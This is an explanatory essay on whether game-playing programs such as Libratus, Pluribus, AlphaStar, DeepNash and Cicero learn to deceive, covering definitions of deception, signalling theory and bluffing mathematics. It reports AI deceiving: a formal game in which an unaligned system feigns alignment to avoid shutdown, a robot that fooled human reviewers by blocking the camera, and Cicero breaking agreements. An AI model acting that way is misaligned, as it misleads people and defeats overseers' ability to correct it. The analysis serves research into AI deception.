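# Deception and manipulation in AI trained for strategic games

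## Deception, bluffing and the incentives that reward them

AI researchers have long tested their programs on games because games have fixed rules, a clear score and human experts to compare against. In poker, Stratego, StarCraft, bargaining games and the board game Diplomacy, each player knows things that the others do not, unlike in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. Programs that learned to play these hidden-information games well also learned to mislead. Poker programs, for example, bet heavily on weak hands. Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy and intended to be largely honest, made agreements with human players and then broke them.

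A program trained only to win may start misleading its opponents because of how it was built or because of the task itself. If the cause is how it was built, such as bad training examples or a flawed method, a better-built program would play honestly. If the cause is the task, any sufficiently capable program trained to maximise the same score would learn to mislead in much the same way, and a designer who wants honesty has to change what the score rewards.

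### How programs learn to play

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. The designer specifies the reward but not the tactics. If the designer rewards winning, and a misleading move wins more often than a straightforward one, training makes the misleading move more likely even though nobody asked for it.

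Supervised learning adjusts a program so that its output comes closer to a known correct answer or a recorded example. This doesn't guarantee honesty, because a program that copies records of human poker will copy human bluffs. But the training encourages deception only to the extent that the records contain it.

Many game programs also train through self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Their opponents improve as they do, so the programs can become better than any human teacher and find tactics that no human showed them.

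A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in two-player poker. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap. For example, two people haggling over a price both prefer a deal to no deal, but each wants a price that favors them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any other pattern.

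### What counts as deception

Researchers who study deceptive programs do not share a definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

In *AI Deception*, a survey of cases, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to leave others with false beliefs while optimising for something other than accuracy, such as winning. They define it this way because the useful question for someone trying to reduce risk is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

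The word "systematic" separates deception from error. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, suggest how to tell the two apart from a system's behavior. A misleading signal looks strategic when it is more likely the more it benefits the sender, when it recurs in similar situations, and when controlled changes to the signal alter what the receiver does.

Many philosophers hold that deceiving is always intentional, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors applied this requirement to machines in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace and colleagues summarise that account, one agent deceives another about a claim when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the claim,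 the claim is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently had it observed the claim to be false.

Intention also has a behavioural test, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define in causal terms in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage standing if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since he would still light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed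 regardless.

A poker bluff can pass this stricter test as well as the looser one. Suppose a program bets 100 chips on a weak hand and the opponent folds. If the opponent had been certain to fold without the bet, betting nothing would have served the program just as well, so the program intended the fold. The opponent acted as though the hand were strong, while the program did not if it would have folded to a raise that a strong hand would call.

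The definitions differ on whether imitation is deceptive. Language models often repeat the common misconception that cracking one's knuckles can lead to arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deceptive because the model was trained to predict text, not to state truths. Under the stricter definition it is not necessarily deceptive, because the model may operate as though the claim were true.

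According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which urges caution about describing AI in mental terms, an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers find it hard to establish that a chatbot has done this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour, but reports problems in applying even this pragmatic approach to language models. Game programs are easier cases because the record of a poker hand includes the cards the program held.

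Bluffs, feints and lies are particular ways of misleading. A bluff is an action that represents a weak position as strong, as when a haggling shopper walks towards the door although she has nowhere else to buy the lamp. A feint is a visible move that suggests an attack the player does not mean to make, as when a footballer drops a shoulder to the left and runs right. Neither is a lie, because neither is a statement. A lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own model or plan at the time, as when a child who is eating cake says she has not touched it.

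A broken promise is an action that contradicts an earlier commitment, even if the commitment was sincere. Someone who promises to help a friend move house and goes to the beach instead has broken a promise. If they already intended to go to the beach when they made the promise, they also lied. Concealment means holding back a truth, as when a house seller doesn't mention that the cellar floods. Philosophers disagree over whether this is deception, since the buyer may be merely ignorant and not mistaken. Manipulation means steering another agent's choices by bypassing or corrupting its judgement, and it doesn't require falsehood. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues describe a video recommender that scores a point whenever the user watches. It can earn the maximum score by offering either the comedy or drama the user prefers or something addictive.

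### When misleading pays

A learner can gain by misleading another agent only if three conditions hold. The other agent's beliefs must affect the learner's score, or there is no reason to mislead it. Their interests must conflict, so that one gains from a choice that harms the other, or the learner would only be hurting itself. And something must be hidden, such as cards, preferences or plans. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) proved a formal counterpart to this third condition in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, showing that, under their definition, no agent has an incentive to deceive another about something the other directly observes.

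How much must two people's interests conflict before one stops believing what the other says? Suppose a buyer is looking at a car that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The seller knows which it is and can say "sound" or "faulty" without penalty. The buyer then buys or walks away. The seller could be the buyer's sister, who shares the buyer's interests, or a dealer, who profits from any sale.

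| Outcome | Buyer | Sister | Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a sound car | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Buys a faulty car | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer believes the sister, the sister does best by telling the truth, and neither has a reason to change. The buyer averages half a point, earning 1 when the car is sound and 0 when it is faulty. The dealer's payoffs differ from the sister's in only one cell, but that is enough to make honesty unstable. If the buyer believed the dealer, the dealer would say "sound" about faulty cars too and earn 1 instead of 0. The word would then carry no information, and a buyer going by the even odds alone would expect half of 1 plus half of −2, which is −0.5, and would not buy. The dealer would lose as well, because even a sound car would no longer sell.

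Now suppose that selling a faulty car leads to complaints that cost the dealer c. Lying about a faulty car then earns 1 − c, so the dealer stays honest if c is at least 1 and lies if it is less.

With only two states, credibility disappears all at once. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how it declines when there are many states. In their best-known example, the speaker observes a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a costless message. The listener then picks an action and wants it to match the number. The speaker wants it higher by a fixed amount, the bias, and each loses more the further the action is from their own ideal. The speaker can reveal the number exactly only if there is no bias. Otherwise the speaker would exaggerate and the listener would discount the report, so in equilibrium the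 speaker reveals only which of a few intervals contains the number.

At a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so speakers who see lower or higher values have no reason to misreport. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information.

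Lies work badly when the speaker has nothing to lose by telling them and the listener understands the speaker's incentives. They still work against listeners who have not adjusted for those incentives, which may include people who expect some honesty. Actions can remain informative even then, if anyone faking them stands to lose enough. A bet is one such action because the bettor can lose the chips.

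Ward, Toni and Belardinelli analyzed a game in which the penalty for faking is too small to deter it. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and only the system observes which. It chooses whether to help humans, and a human overseer then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for a shutdown, plus 1 for acting in line with its type or −1 for acting against it. The overseer gets 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one. If both types acted openly, the overseer would shut down the systems that did not help and score 1 every time. But an unaligned system that acts openly scores −9, and one that pretends to be aligned scores 9. In the equilibrium they describe, both types help, the overseer leaves both running, and the overseer's average score falls from 1 to 0. This result depends on the system being able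 to find the higher-scoring policy, but not on how it was built.

### Whether a permitted bluff deceives

Poker players may reasonably object to calling bluffing deception, because the rules allow it, everyone at the table knows that, and players agree to it by sitting down.

Bluffing can deceive people even when they have agreed to play a game that allows it. Two arguments in the philosophical literature could be used to defend bluffing, but both concern lying, and a bluff is not a lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions, each aware that the other does the same. When one says "That is the highest I can go", he does not guarantee that this is true, so by Carson's definition he is not lying. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths, because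 consent removes the wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing a police uniform. Agreeing to a game with bluffs in it also does not tell a player which bets are bluffs. Carson's negotiators may fool nobody because neither believes the other, whereas a large bet in poker does make people fold better hands.

Game theory makes the objection harder to answer. Against an opponent at equilibrium, a strong player may correctly estimate that a bet has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, and still fold. The estimate is accurate, so the player arguably has no false belief. Under Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's definition, the opponent can still have an incentive to deceive, because the player acts differently than they would if they saw the opponent's cards. It is less clear whether the bluff counts as deception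 under Park and colleagues' definition. Permitted bluffing is best described as deception in a limited sense. It is good evidence that training for a score can produce misleading play, but weak evidence that the same program would mislead people who had not agreed to the game.

An act can mislead someone without wronging them, as a surprise party does. A bluff among willing players is similar, but the same tactic used against a pensioner selling her house could be a serious wrong. Even when the rules of a game leave a bluffed player with no grounds for complaint, the player may still have been misled.

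### A comparison without an opponent

If programs learn to mislead because their task rewards it, a capable program trained on a different kind of task should show no sign of it. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins, is a useful case because its work was difficult and valuable but did not involve outmanoeuvring anyone. It learned largely from structures that laboratories had already determined. It had nobody to deceive, and a protein folds the same way whatever the program predicts. AlphaFold also differs from the game programs in its training method and the kind of output it produces, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of the task. It does show that a program can learn to do something hard without learning to mislead.

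## Poker programs and calculated bluffing

A person can calculate by hand whether to bluff in a small enough poker game. The calculation depends only on the payoffs, not on how the player learned, so it shows what the game rewards. Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, is far too large to solve by hand. But Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that learned it without studying human play, also ended up bluffing because the payoffs reward it.

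### What a bluff is worth

Two players are contesting a pot of 1, with one round of betting left. The bettor holds the winning hand half the time, and only she knows whether she holds it. She can bet 1 or decline to bet, which is called checking. If she checks, the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, her opponent can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 1 of his own, after which the better hand takes the pot and both bets.

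If she never bluffs, she bets all her winning hands and checks all her losing ones. Her opponent soon works out that a bet means a winning hand and folds to every bet. She earns 1 with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one, an average of 0.50.

Suppose she also bets half of her losing hands. In four typical hands, she bets both of her winners and one of her two losers, so one bet in three is a bluff. When her opponent calls, he gains 2 (the pot and her bet) a third of the time and loses 1 the other two-thirds, so he averages zero. Folding also earns him zero, so he is indifferent between calling and folding. If he always folds, she collects 1 on three hands out of four, an average of 0.75. If he always calls, the four hands earn her 2, 2, −1 and 0, again an average of 0.75.

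Bluffing with every losing hand is no better than never bluffing, because the opponent can call every time.

| Share of losing hands she bets | Her average if he always folds to a bet | Her average if he always calls | What his better reply leaves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she bets a fraction b of her losing hands, she earns 0.5 + 0.5b against an opponent who always folds and 1 − 0.5b against one who always calls. An opponent who knows b will choose the response that earns her less. Her earnings against such an opponent are highest when the two amounts are equal, at b = 0.5.

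The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average at this equilibrium. Her opponent's best defence is to call half of her bets, so a bluff wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, and she would do just as well to check. The whole improvement comes from her winning hands, which earn 2 when he calls and 1 when he folds. That averages 1.5, compared with 1 for the bettor who never bluffed. Bluffing helps her because it makes him call bets he would otherwise fold to. Even a bluff that he catches helps her if it makes him more willing to call the next time.

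If her cards were face up, he would call every bluff and fold to every winning bet, and she would be back to 0.50. Hiding her cards is therefore worth a quarter of the pot to her, but only if she bluffs.

A player can bluff more often when she makes larger bets. If the pot is 1 and the bet is B, the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when a share B/(1 + 2B) of the player's bets are bluffs. That share is a third for a bet the size of the pot, and about 49% for a bet of 20 times the pot.

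The mathematician Harold Kuhn published a full solution of a miniature poker game in 1950. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in 1 and receive one card, and the only bet allowed is 1. If the first player checks, the second player's equilibrium strategy is to bet every king and one jack in three, although a jack always loses when the players show their cards. The first player can bet her jacks at any rate from zero to one in three, and these strategies are all equally good as long as she bets her kings three times as often. The three-to-one ratio follows from the formula above, because the bet is half the pot and a quarter of the bets should therefore be bluffs.

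### How self-play arrives at a bluff

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and combines them with five shared face-up cards. There are four rounds of betting, and in the no-limit version a player can bet any amount up to all of her chips. The two-player no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points with bets in whole dollars.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus and Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Facebook (now Meta) on Pluribus. Both learned through versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced in 2007. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) write that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used a variant of it.

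The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews every decision that one of the players made and calculates what each of the other available actions would have earned. It can do this because it has every player's strategy and can simulate how the hand would have continued.

The program then compares each action with the average result of its current strategy. Suppose that in some situation the strategy bets half the time and checks half the time, and that betting would have earned 3 and checking 1. The average is 2, so the program adds 1 to a running total for betting and subtracts 1 from the total for checking. These totals are the counterfactual regrets. A high total means the program would have done better so far by choosing that action more often.

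In the most common version, the program next chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If the totals are 30 for betting and 10 for checking, it bets three times out of four. It then updates another player's strategy in the same way and repeats the process over a huge number of hands.

In the small game above, both players would start by playing at random. Half of all bets would then be bluffs, so calling would earn more than folding, and the opponent would call more. Bluffs would start to lose money, so the bettor would check more of her losing hands. Once nearly all her bets were with winning hands, calling would lose money, he would fold more, and bluffing would become profitable again. This cycle would continue, but the players' average strategies over all the hands would approach the equilibrium, in which she bluffs with half of her losing hands and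 he calls half of her bets.

This is why the algorithm keeps an average strategy as well as a current one. As the number of hands grows, the average regret for every action shrinks towards zero, and in a two-player zero-sum game this guarantees that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. In practice, a variant of the algorithm produced a program for two-player limit hold'em, a simpler version of the game in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The program was so close to equilibrium that a perfect opponent could expect to win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand.

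This procedure contains no explicit instruction to bluff. The program can bet with any hand, and the regrets determine how often it bets weak ones. Sandholm said that the team "didn't actually look at any data, just the rules of the game", according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose machines ran Libratus. That slightly overstates the case, because the designers based most of the bet sizes that Libratus could consider on those used by earlier poker programs, although these sizes did not specify which hands to bet.

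Self-play also led Pluribus to drop tactics that worked poorly. Early in training, it experimented with limping, which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. It gradually stopped, consistent with human experts' advice against limping from nearly every seat at the table. But it kept "donk betting", which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, and did so far more often than professionals, who mostly regard it as a mistake. A program copying human habits would not have differed from them in this way, so Pluribus probably did not copy its bluffs from humans either.

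### Libratus and Pluribus against professionals

Libratus played heads-up (two-player) poker. Before playing, it computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same. In the later betting rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation during play. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes bluffing as "a necessary feature in any competitive poker strategy", and adds that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy.

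Pluribus played the six-player game, where the algorithm no longer guarantees an equilibrium and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player breaks even. If six players each compute an equilibrium separately, they may find different ones, and the resulting combination of strategies may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat strong humans consistently.

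The table gives win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Match | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, heads-up | 4 | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus with five professionals | 13, in rotating groups of five | 10,000 | 48 | standard error 25, p = 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional | 2, playing separately | 10,000 | 32 | standard error 15, p = 0.014 |

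The Libratus result is the most secure. Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in heads-up poker, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared a $200,000 prize pool according to how well they did. It won an average of $14.70 a hand with a big blind of $100, and it beat each of them individually. The p-value treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match. Brown and Sandholm offer it mainly to indicate how much luck could matter, and they regard a margin this large over 120,000 hands as unambiguous.

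The Pluribus results are less certain. All 13 professionals in the first match had won more than $1 million at poker, and they included the four who had lost to Libratus. Pluribus won about $4.80 a hand from them, after a statistical correction that removed some of the luck. The p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was better than its opponents. A conventional two-sided 95% range runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero, while the range for the second match is about 3 to 61. One of the two professionals in that match, Chris Ferguson, lost by an amount that could easily have been chance (25, with a standard error of 20), while Darren Elias lost by 40, with a standard error of 22. Pluribus won both matches, so it was probably stronger than the professionals, but 20,000 hands are too few to show by how much.

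Pluribus learned to bluff effectively at a six-player table without an enormous model or budget, and with far less computation than Libratus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that developing Libratus's strategies took about 15 million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core running for an hour. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* reports 19 million. Pluribus computed its initial strategy in 12,400 core hours over eight days, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of rented computing.

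These win rates do not measure how much bluffing contributed, because neither experiment tested the professionals against a version of the program that could not bluff. The evidence that bluffing mattered comes from the mathematics and from the players' accounts.

Les told Synced (2019) that Pluribus was "an absolute monster bluffer" and much more efficient at bluffing than most humans. Elias told Carnegie Mellon that its main strength was consistently mixing its actions at random, which most people cannot do. According to Quartz, he also noticed that Pluribus bet and bluffed in large amounts, and he was trying to use the tactic himself.

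Libratus had also used unusual bet sizes. In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus would bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. They said the program could balance ten bet sizes, compared with one or two for people. In the small game, a bet of 20 times the pot can be a bluff nearly half the time without becoming unprofitable. Real hold'em is more complicated, since a player rarely knows for certain whether her hand will win, but very large bets make it similarly hard for opponents to decide whether to call.

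Park and colleagues include Pluribus in their survey of deceptive AI based on a video of one hand, in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the professionals folded. Carnegie Mellon published the clip with a caption calling the bet "a massive bluff". A single hand that the university picked for publicity shows only that the program could bluff. The case that it bluffed systematically rests on how it computed its strategy. The survey also mistakenly credits Pluribus with the first superhuman performance in heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em. Pluribus played at six-player tables, and Libratus had beaten professionals heads-up two years earlier.

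### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

Human bluffers often consider whether an opponent is tired, has just lost a big pot, or thinks they are cautious, but neither program did anything like this.

Libratus took in its own cards, the shared cards and the bets in the current hand. It never received its opponents' cards, even after they had shown them, and it ignored how long people took to act. The designers had agreed not to use timing cues, although the humans could use any that Libratus gave away. Pluribus chose its actions by a method that did not adapt to its opponents' tendencies, and it had no information about who they were. It would have bluffed as often against Les as against a beginner who played the same hands in the same way.

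Neither program could deceive anyone if deception requires an idea of what a particular person believes, but both took account of what their bets would reveal. At each decision, Pluribus tracked how likely it would have been to reach that point with each hand it could be holding. It worked out how to act with every one of those hands, balanced the actions so that an opponent could not infer its cards from them, and then made the play for the hand it actually held. An opponent who knew the program's strategy perfectly would calculate the same probabilities. Pluribus therefore modeled what such an opponent could infer, not what Les or Elias thought.

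It also allowed for opponents who might change strategy. When it looked ahead, it assumed that each player could continue with any of four strategies: the one it had computed in advance, or versions of that one that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This helped it avoid plans that an opponent could exploit by switching. For example, if it always bluffed in some situation, an opponent who leaned towards calling would profit. But it used the same four strategies regardless of who it was playing.

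Deception, as Park and colleagues define it, does not require a model of another mind, and neither does the causal test of intention set out earlier. They describe a simulated robot that researchers trained to grasp a ball, with human reviewers judging its success from a camera image. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to have grasped it. It was not aware of the reviewers, but its reward depended on what they believed. Similarly, a hoverfly's wasp-like stripes can fool a bird although the fly has no idea what birds think.

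Les's account supports the earlier objection that a player who judges the odds of a bluff correctly has no false belief. He said that a player facing one of Pluribus's bets was under a lot of pressure and knew that it was "very likely it could be bluffing". He knew that the program bluffed but could not tell when. This matches the small game, in which the bettor gains even if her opponent knows exactly how often she bluffs.

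The experiment with 13 professionals supports the same conclusion. Each player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could study their habits over 12 days, and Brown and Sandholm write in the supplement to the Pluribus paper that they made no effort to disguise which player was the program. The professionals knew they were playing a program and still lost on average. A well-balanced bluff can work even when opponents know the strategy, as long as the cards stay hidden, whereas a confidence trick usually stops working once the victim knows about it.

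That makes these bluffs closer to concealment than to a tailored lie. They still mislead on particular hands, regularly enough to count as deception in Park and colleagues' behavioural sense. But they are poor evidence that either program could manipulate a specific person, which would involve learning what that person was inclined to believe and exploiting it.

The programs were designed not to tailor their play to individual opponents for technical reasons, not as a safeguard. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons in their papers. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's weakness usually becomes exploitable itself, as in rock-paper-scissors. Also, outside small games, existing methods needed data from too many hands to compete with people at finding weaknesses.

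Libratus learned a little from its opponents. Each night it identified bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its strategy handled poorly, and computed better responses to the three most important. Most of these repairs would help against any player, but one version assumed that opponents would keep using a particular bet size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could count as exploitative, and Libratus used it only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

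## Feints and hidden pieces in StarCraft and Stratego

In the video game StarCraft II and the board game Stratego, players can mislead opponents by moving, because an opponent who sees a piece move has to guess what it is or where it is going. DeepMind built a strong program for each game, AlphaStar for StarCraft II and DeepNash for Stratego. Researchers have described both programs as deceptive, but the evidence is much better for DeepNash.

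### AlphaStar and the fog of war

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Players call the rest the fog of war and send scouts into it to see what the opponent is doing. A player who sees a squad approaching one base cannot tell whether the main army is behind it or on its way to another base.

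DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that learned StarCraft in two stages. It first learned to imitate people from recordings of past games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then used this imitator to start a league of programs that played each other, and reinforcement learning adjusted each one according to its results. DeepMind kept adding new programs branched from existing ones and froze old ones as opponents, so a newcomer had to beat the latest strategies without forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Some programs were also trained toward individual goals, such as beating one particular rival. Over the league's 14 days, each program played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

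In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and MaNa won an exhibition game against a newer prototype. A later version, with restricted reflexes, played anonymously on the public European servers in July 2019 and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, according to Scientific American. In an October 2019 post titled *AlphaStar*, DeepMind announced that the program had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

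### Tracing the claim that AlphaStar feinted

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar learned to send forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there, and that this helped it defeat 99.8% of active players. Their only source for the feint is Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), a Vox article about the January demonstration. The 99.8% figure comes from a version that DeepMind tested months later, so the article cannot show that this version feinted or that it earned its ranking by feinting.

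Other accounts of the January version describe different tactics. DeepMind mentions building more workers than usual and sacrificing two flying units to disrupt an opponent's economy, but no feints. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, says that MaNa won the exhibition game by scouting carefully and building a stronger army than AlphaStar's, which was made up mostly of Stalkers. Many observers thought AlphaStar had won its earlier games because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Rick Korzekwa, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), thinks this explanation is mostly correct, although he finds AlphaStar's play harder to compare with a human's than it looks.

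The January games also cannot show that any one program feinted systematically. DeepMind used a different member of the league for each of the ten games against TLO and MaNa, so nobody could see whether the same program repeated a manoeuvre in a similar situation. Neither DeepMind's post nor Park and colleagues' survey reports a test of whether any movement was meant to mislead.

If AlphaStar did feint, it may have copied the tactic from people. Human players feint, and AlphaStar kept other human habits throughout its training. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than TLO or MaNa, the professionals it played. DeepMind attributes this partly to its initial training on replays of human games. MaNa was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". TLO said it also used strategies he had never thought of, so it did not only copy people.

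League training would have tended to remove copied feints that lost games. Early in the league, for example, programs favoured risky early attacks, which they later abandoned. A feint that survived was probably at least harmless, but its survival does not show that the reward encouraged it. A better test would compare how often the program feinted before and after league training, but DeepMind's post does not include that comparison.

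*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information, simpler than StarCraft, through self-play and was rewarded only for the result. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Feints in a program trained this way would be stronger evidence that the game itself rewards them.

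### How DeepNash learned Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Both players can see where every piece is, but they don't know an opposing piece's rank until it fights. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, the players reveal both ranks and remove the lower-ranked piece, or both pieces if the ranks are equal. The strongest piece is the Marshal, ranked 10. The weak Spy can capture the Marshal, but only if the Spy attacks. Bombs and the Flag cannot move.

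*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash learned both the opening arrangement and the moves through self-play, without any human games. DeepNash computed a probability for each possible move from its own pieces, the public information about both sides and the last 40 moves. It did not look ahead during play or explicitly estimate the ranks of its opponent's pieces.

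Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as the bettor and her opponent did in the small poker game. The poker programs' algorithm dealt with this by averaging its strategies, but it stored totals for every situation, and Stratego has far too many situations for that.

DeepNash used Regularised Nash Dynamics, which changes the rewards during training to stop the cycling. It starts with a reference strategy. If a player chooses an action with probability p and the reference strategy chooses it with probability r, the player's reward falls by η log(p/r), where η scales the change. If p is less than r, the reward rises instead. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. With these altered rewards, learning settles at a single pair of strategies. That pair becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

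Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. They start with a reference that shows heads 99.9% of the time and an η of 0.2. Learning first settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, and then about 48% and 50%, which is close to the equilibrium. They prove that the method reaches an equilibrium in small games like this one, but in Stratego a neural network can only approximate one. As in poker, Stratego's equilibrium includes bluffs, because an opponent who could read a piece's rank from its movements would always know how to respond.

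DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against human players on the website Gravon, which placed it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

DeepNash's result against human players is less impressive than it looks. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that the final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. A program playing an equilibrium strategy would at least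 break even against anyone in the long run, so DeepNash was probably still some way from equilibrium, although 28 games is a small sample.

### A Scout that passed for a Marshal

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from the Gravon games. In the clearest one, DeepNash chased a piece ranked 8 with a Scout, which is ranked 2. The human knew DeepNash had already lost its 9, so only its 10 could capture an 8 and survive.

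1. DeepNash moved the unrevealed Scout towards the human's 8, whose rank it already knew. Scouts can cross several squares in one move and other pieces only one, so the Scout must have moved a square at a time to keep its disguise.
2. The human retreated instead of attacking, and led the pursuer towards a hidden Spy.
3. The Spy attacked. It would have captured a 10, but it lost to the Scout.

DeepNash had risked a minor piece and removed the main threat to its own 10. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of the program, says the human was convinced the pursuer was the 10.

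The paper does not report asking the player what they believed, but the moves support its interpretation. A Spy that attacks any movable piece other than a 10 is removed from the board, so the attack made sense only if the human thought the pursuer was likely to be the 10. The game therefore provides evidence of both the pursuer's real identity and the human's mistaken belief about it.

In another game, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 in a way that made it look weaker. The human attacked it with an 8 and lost the piece. Perolat and colleagues call representing a strong piece as weak "negative bluffing". In the third game, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the human's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. This helped its 7 capture a 5 a few moves later.

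The researchers say they use words such as "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. Harry Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that they accept these words may refer to mental states DeepNash cannot have. Three selected examples cannot show the regular pattern that Park and colleagues' definition requires. Since DeepNash learned without human games, it could not have copied its bluffs from people.

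### A stronger program with different bluffs

The strongest Stratego program reported so far is Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues also trained through self-play. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with the team's estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. As with Pluribus in poker, studying the program's fixed strategy did not help him much while the identities of its pieces stayed hidden.

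Players told the researchers that Ataraxos moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify. They said it used some bluffs less often than people do, but used others that people consider too risky. These impressions do not measure how often it bluffed or how much it gained, but they suggest that a stronger program does not simply bluff more.

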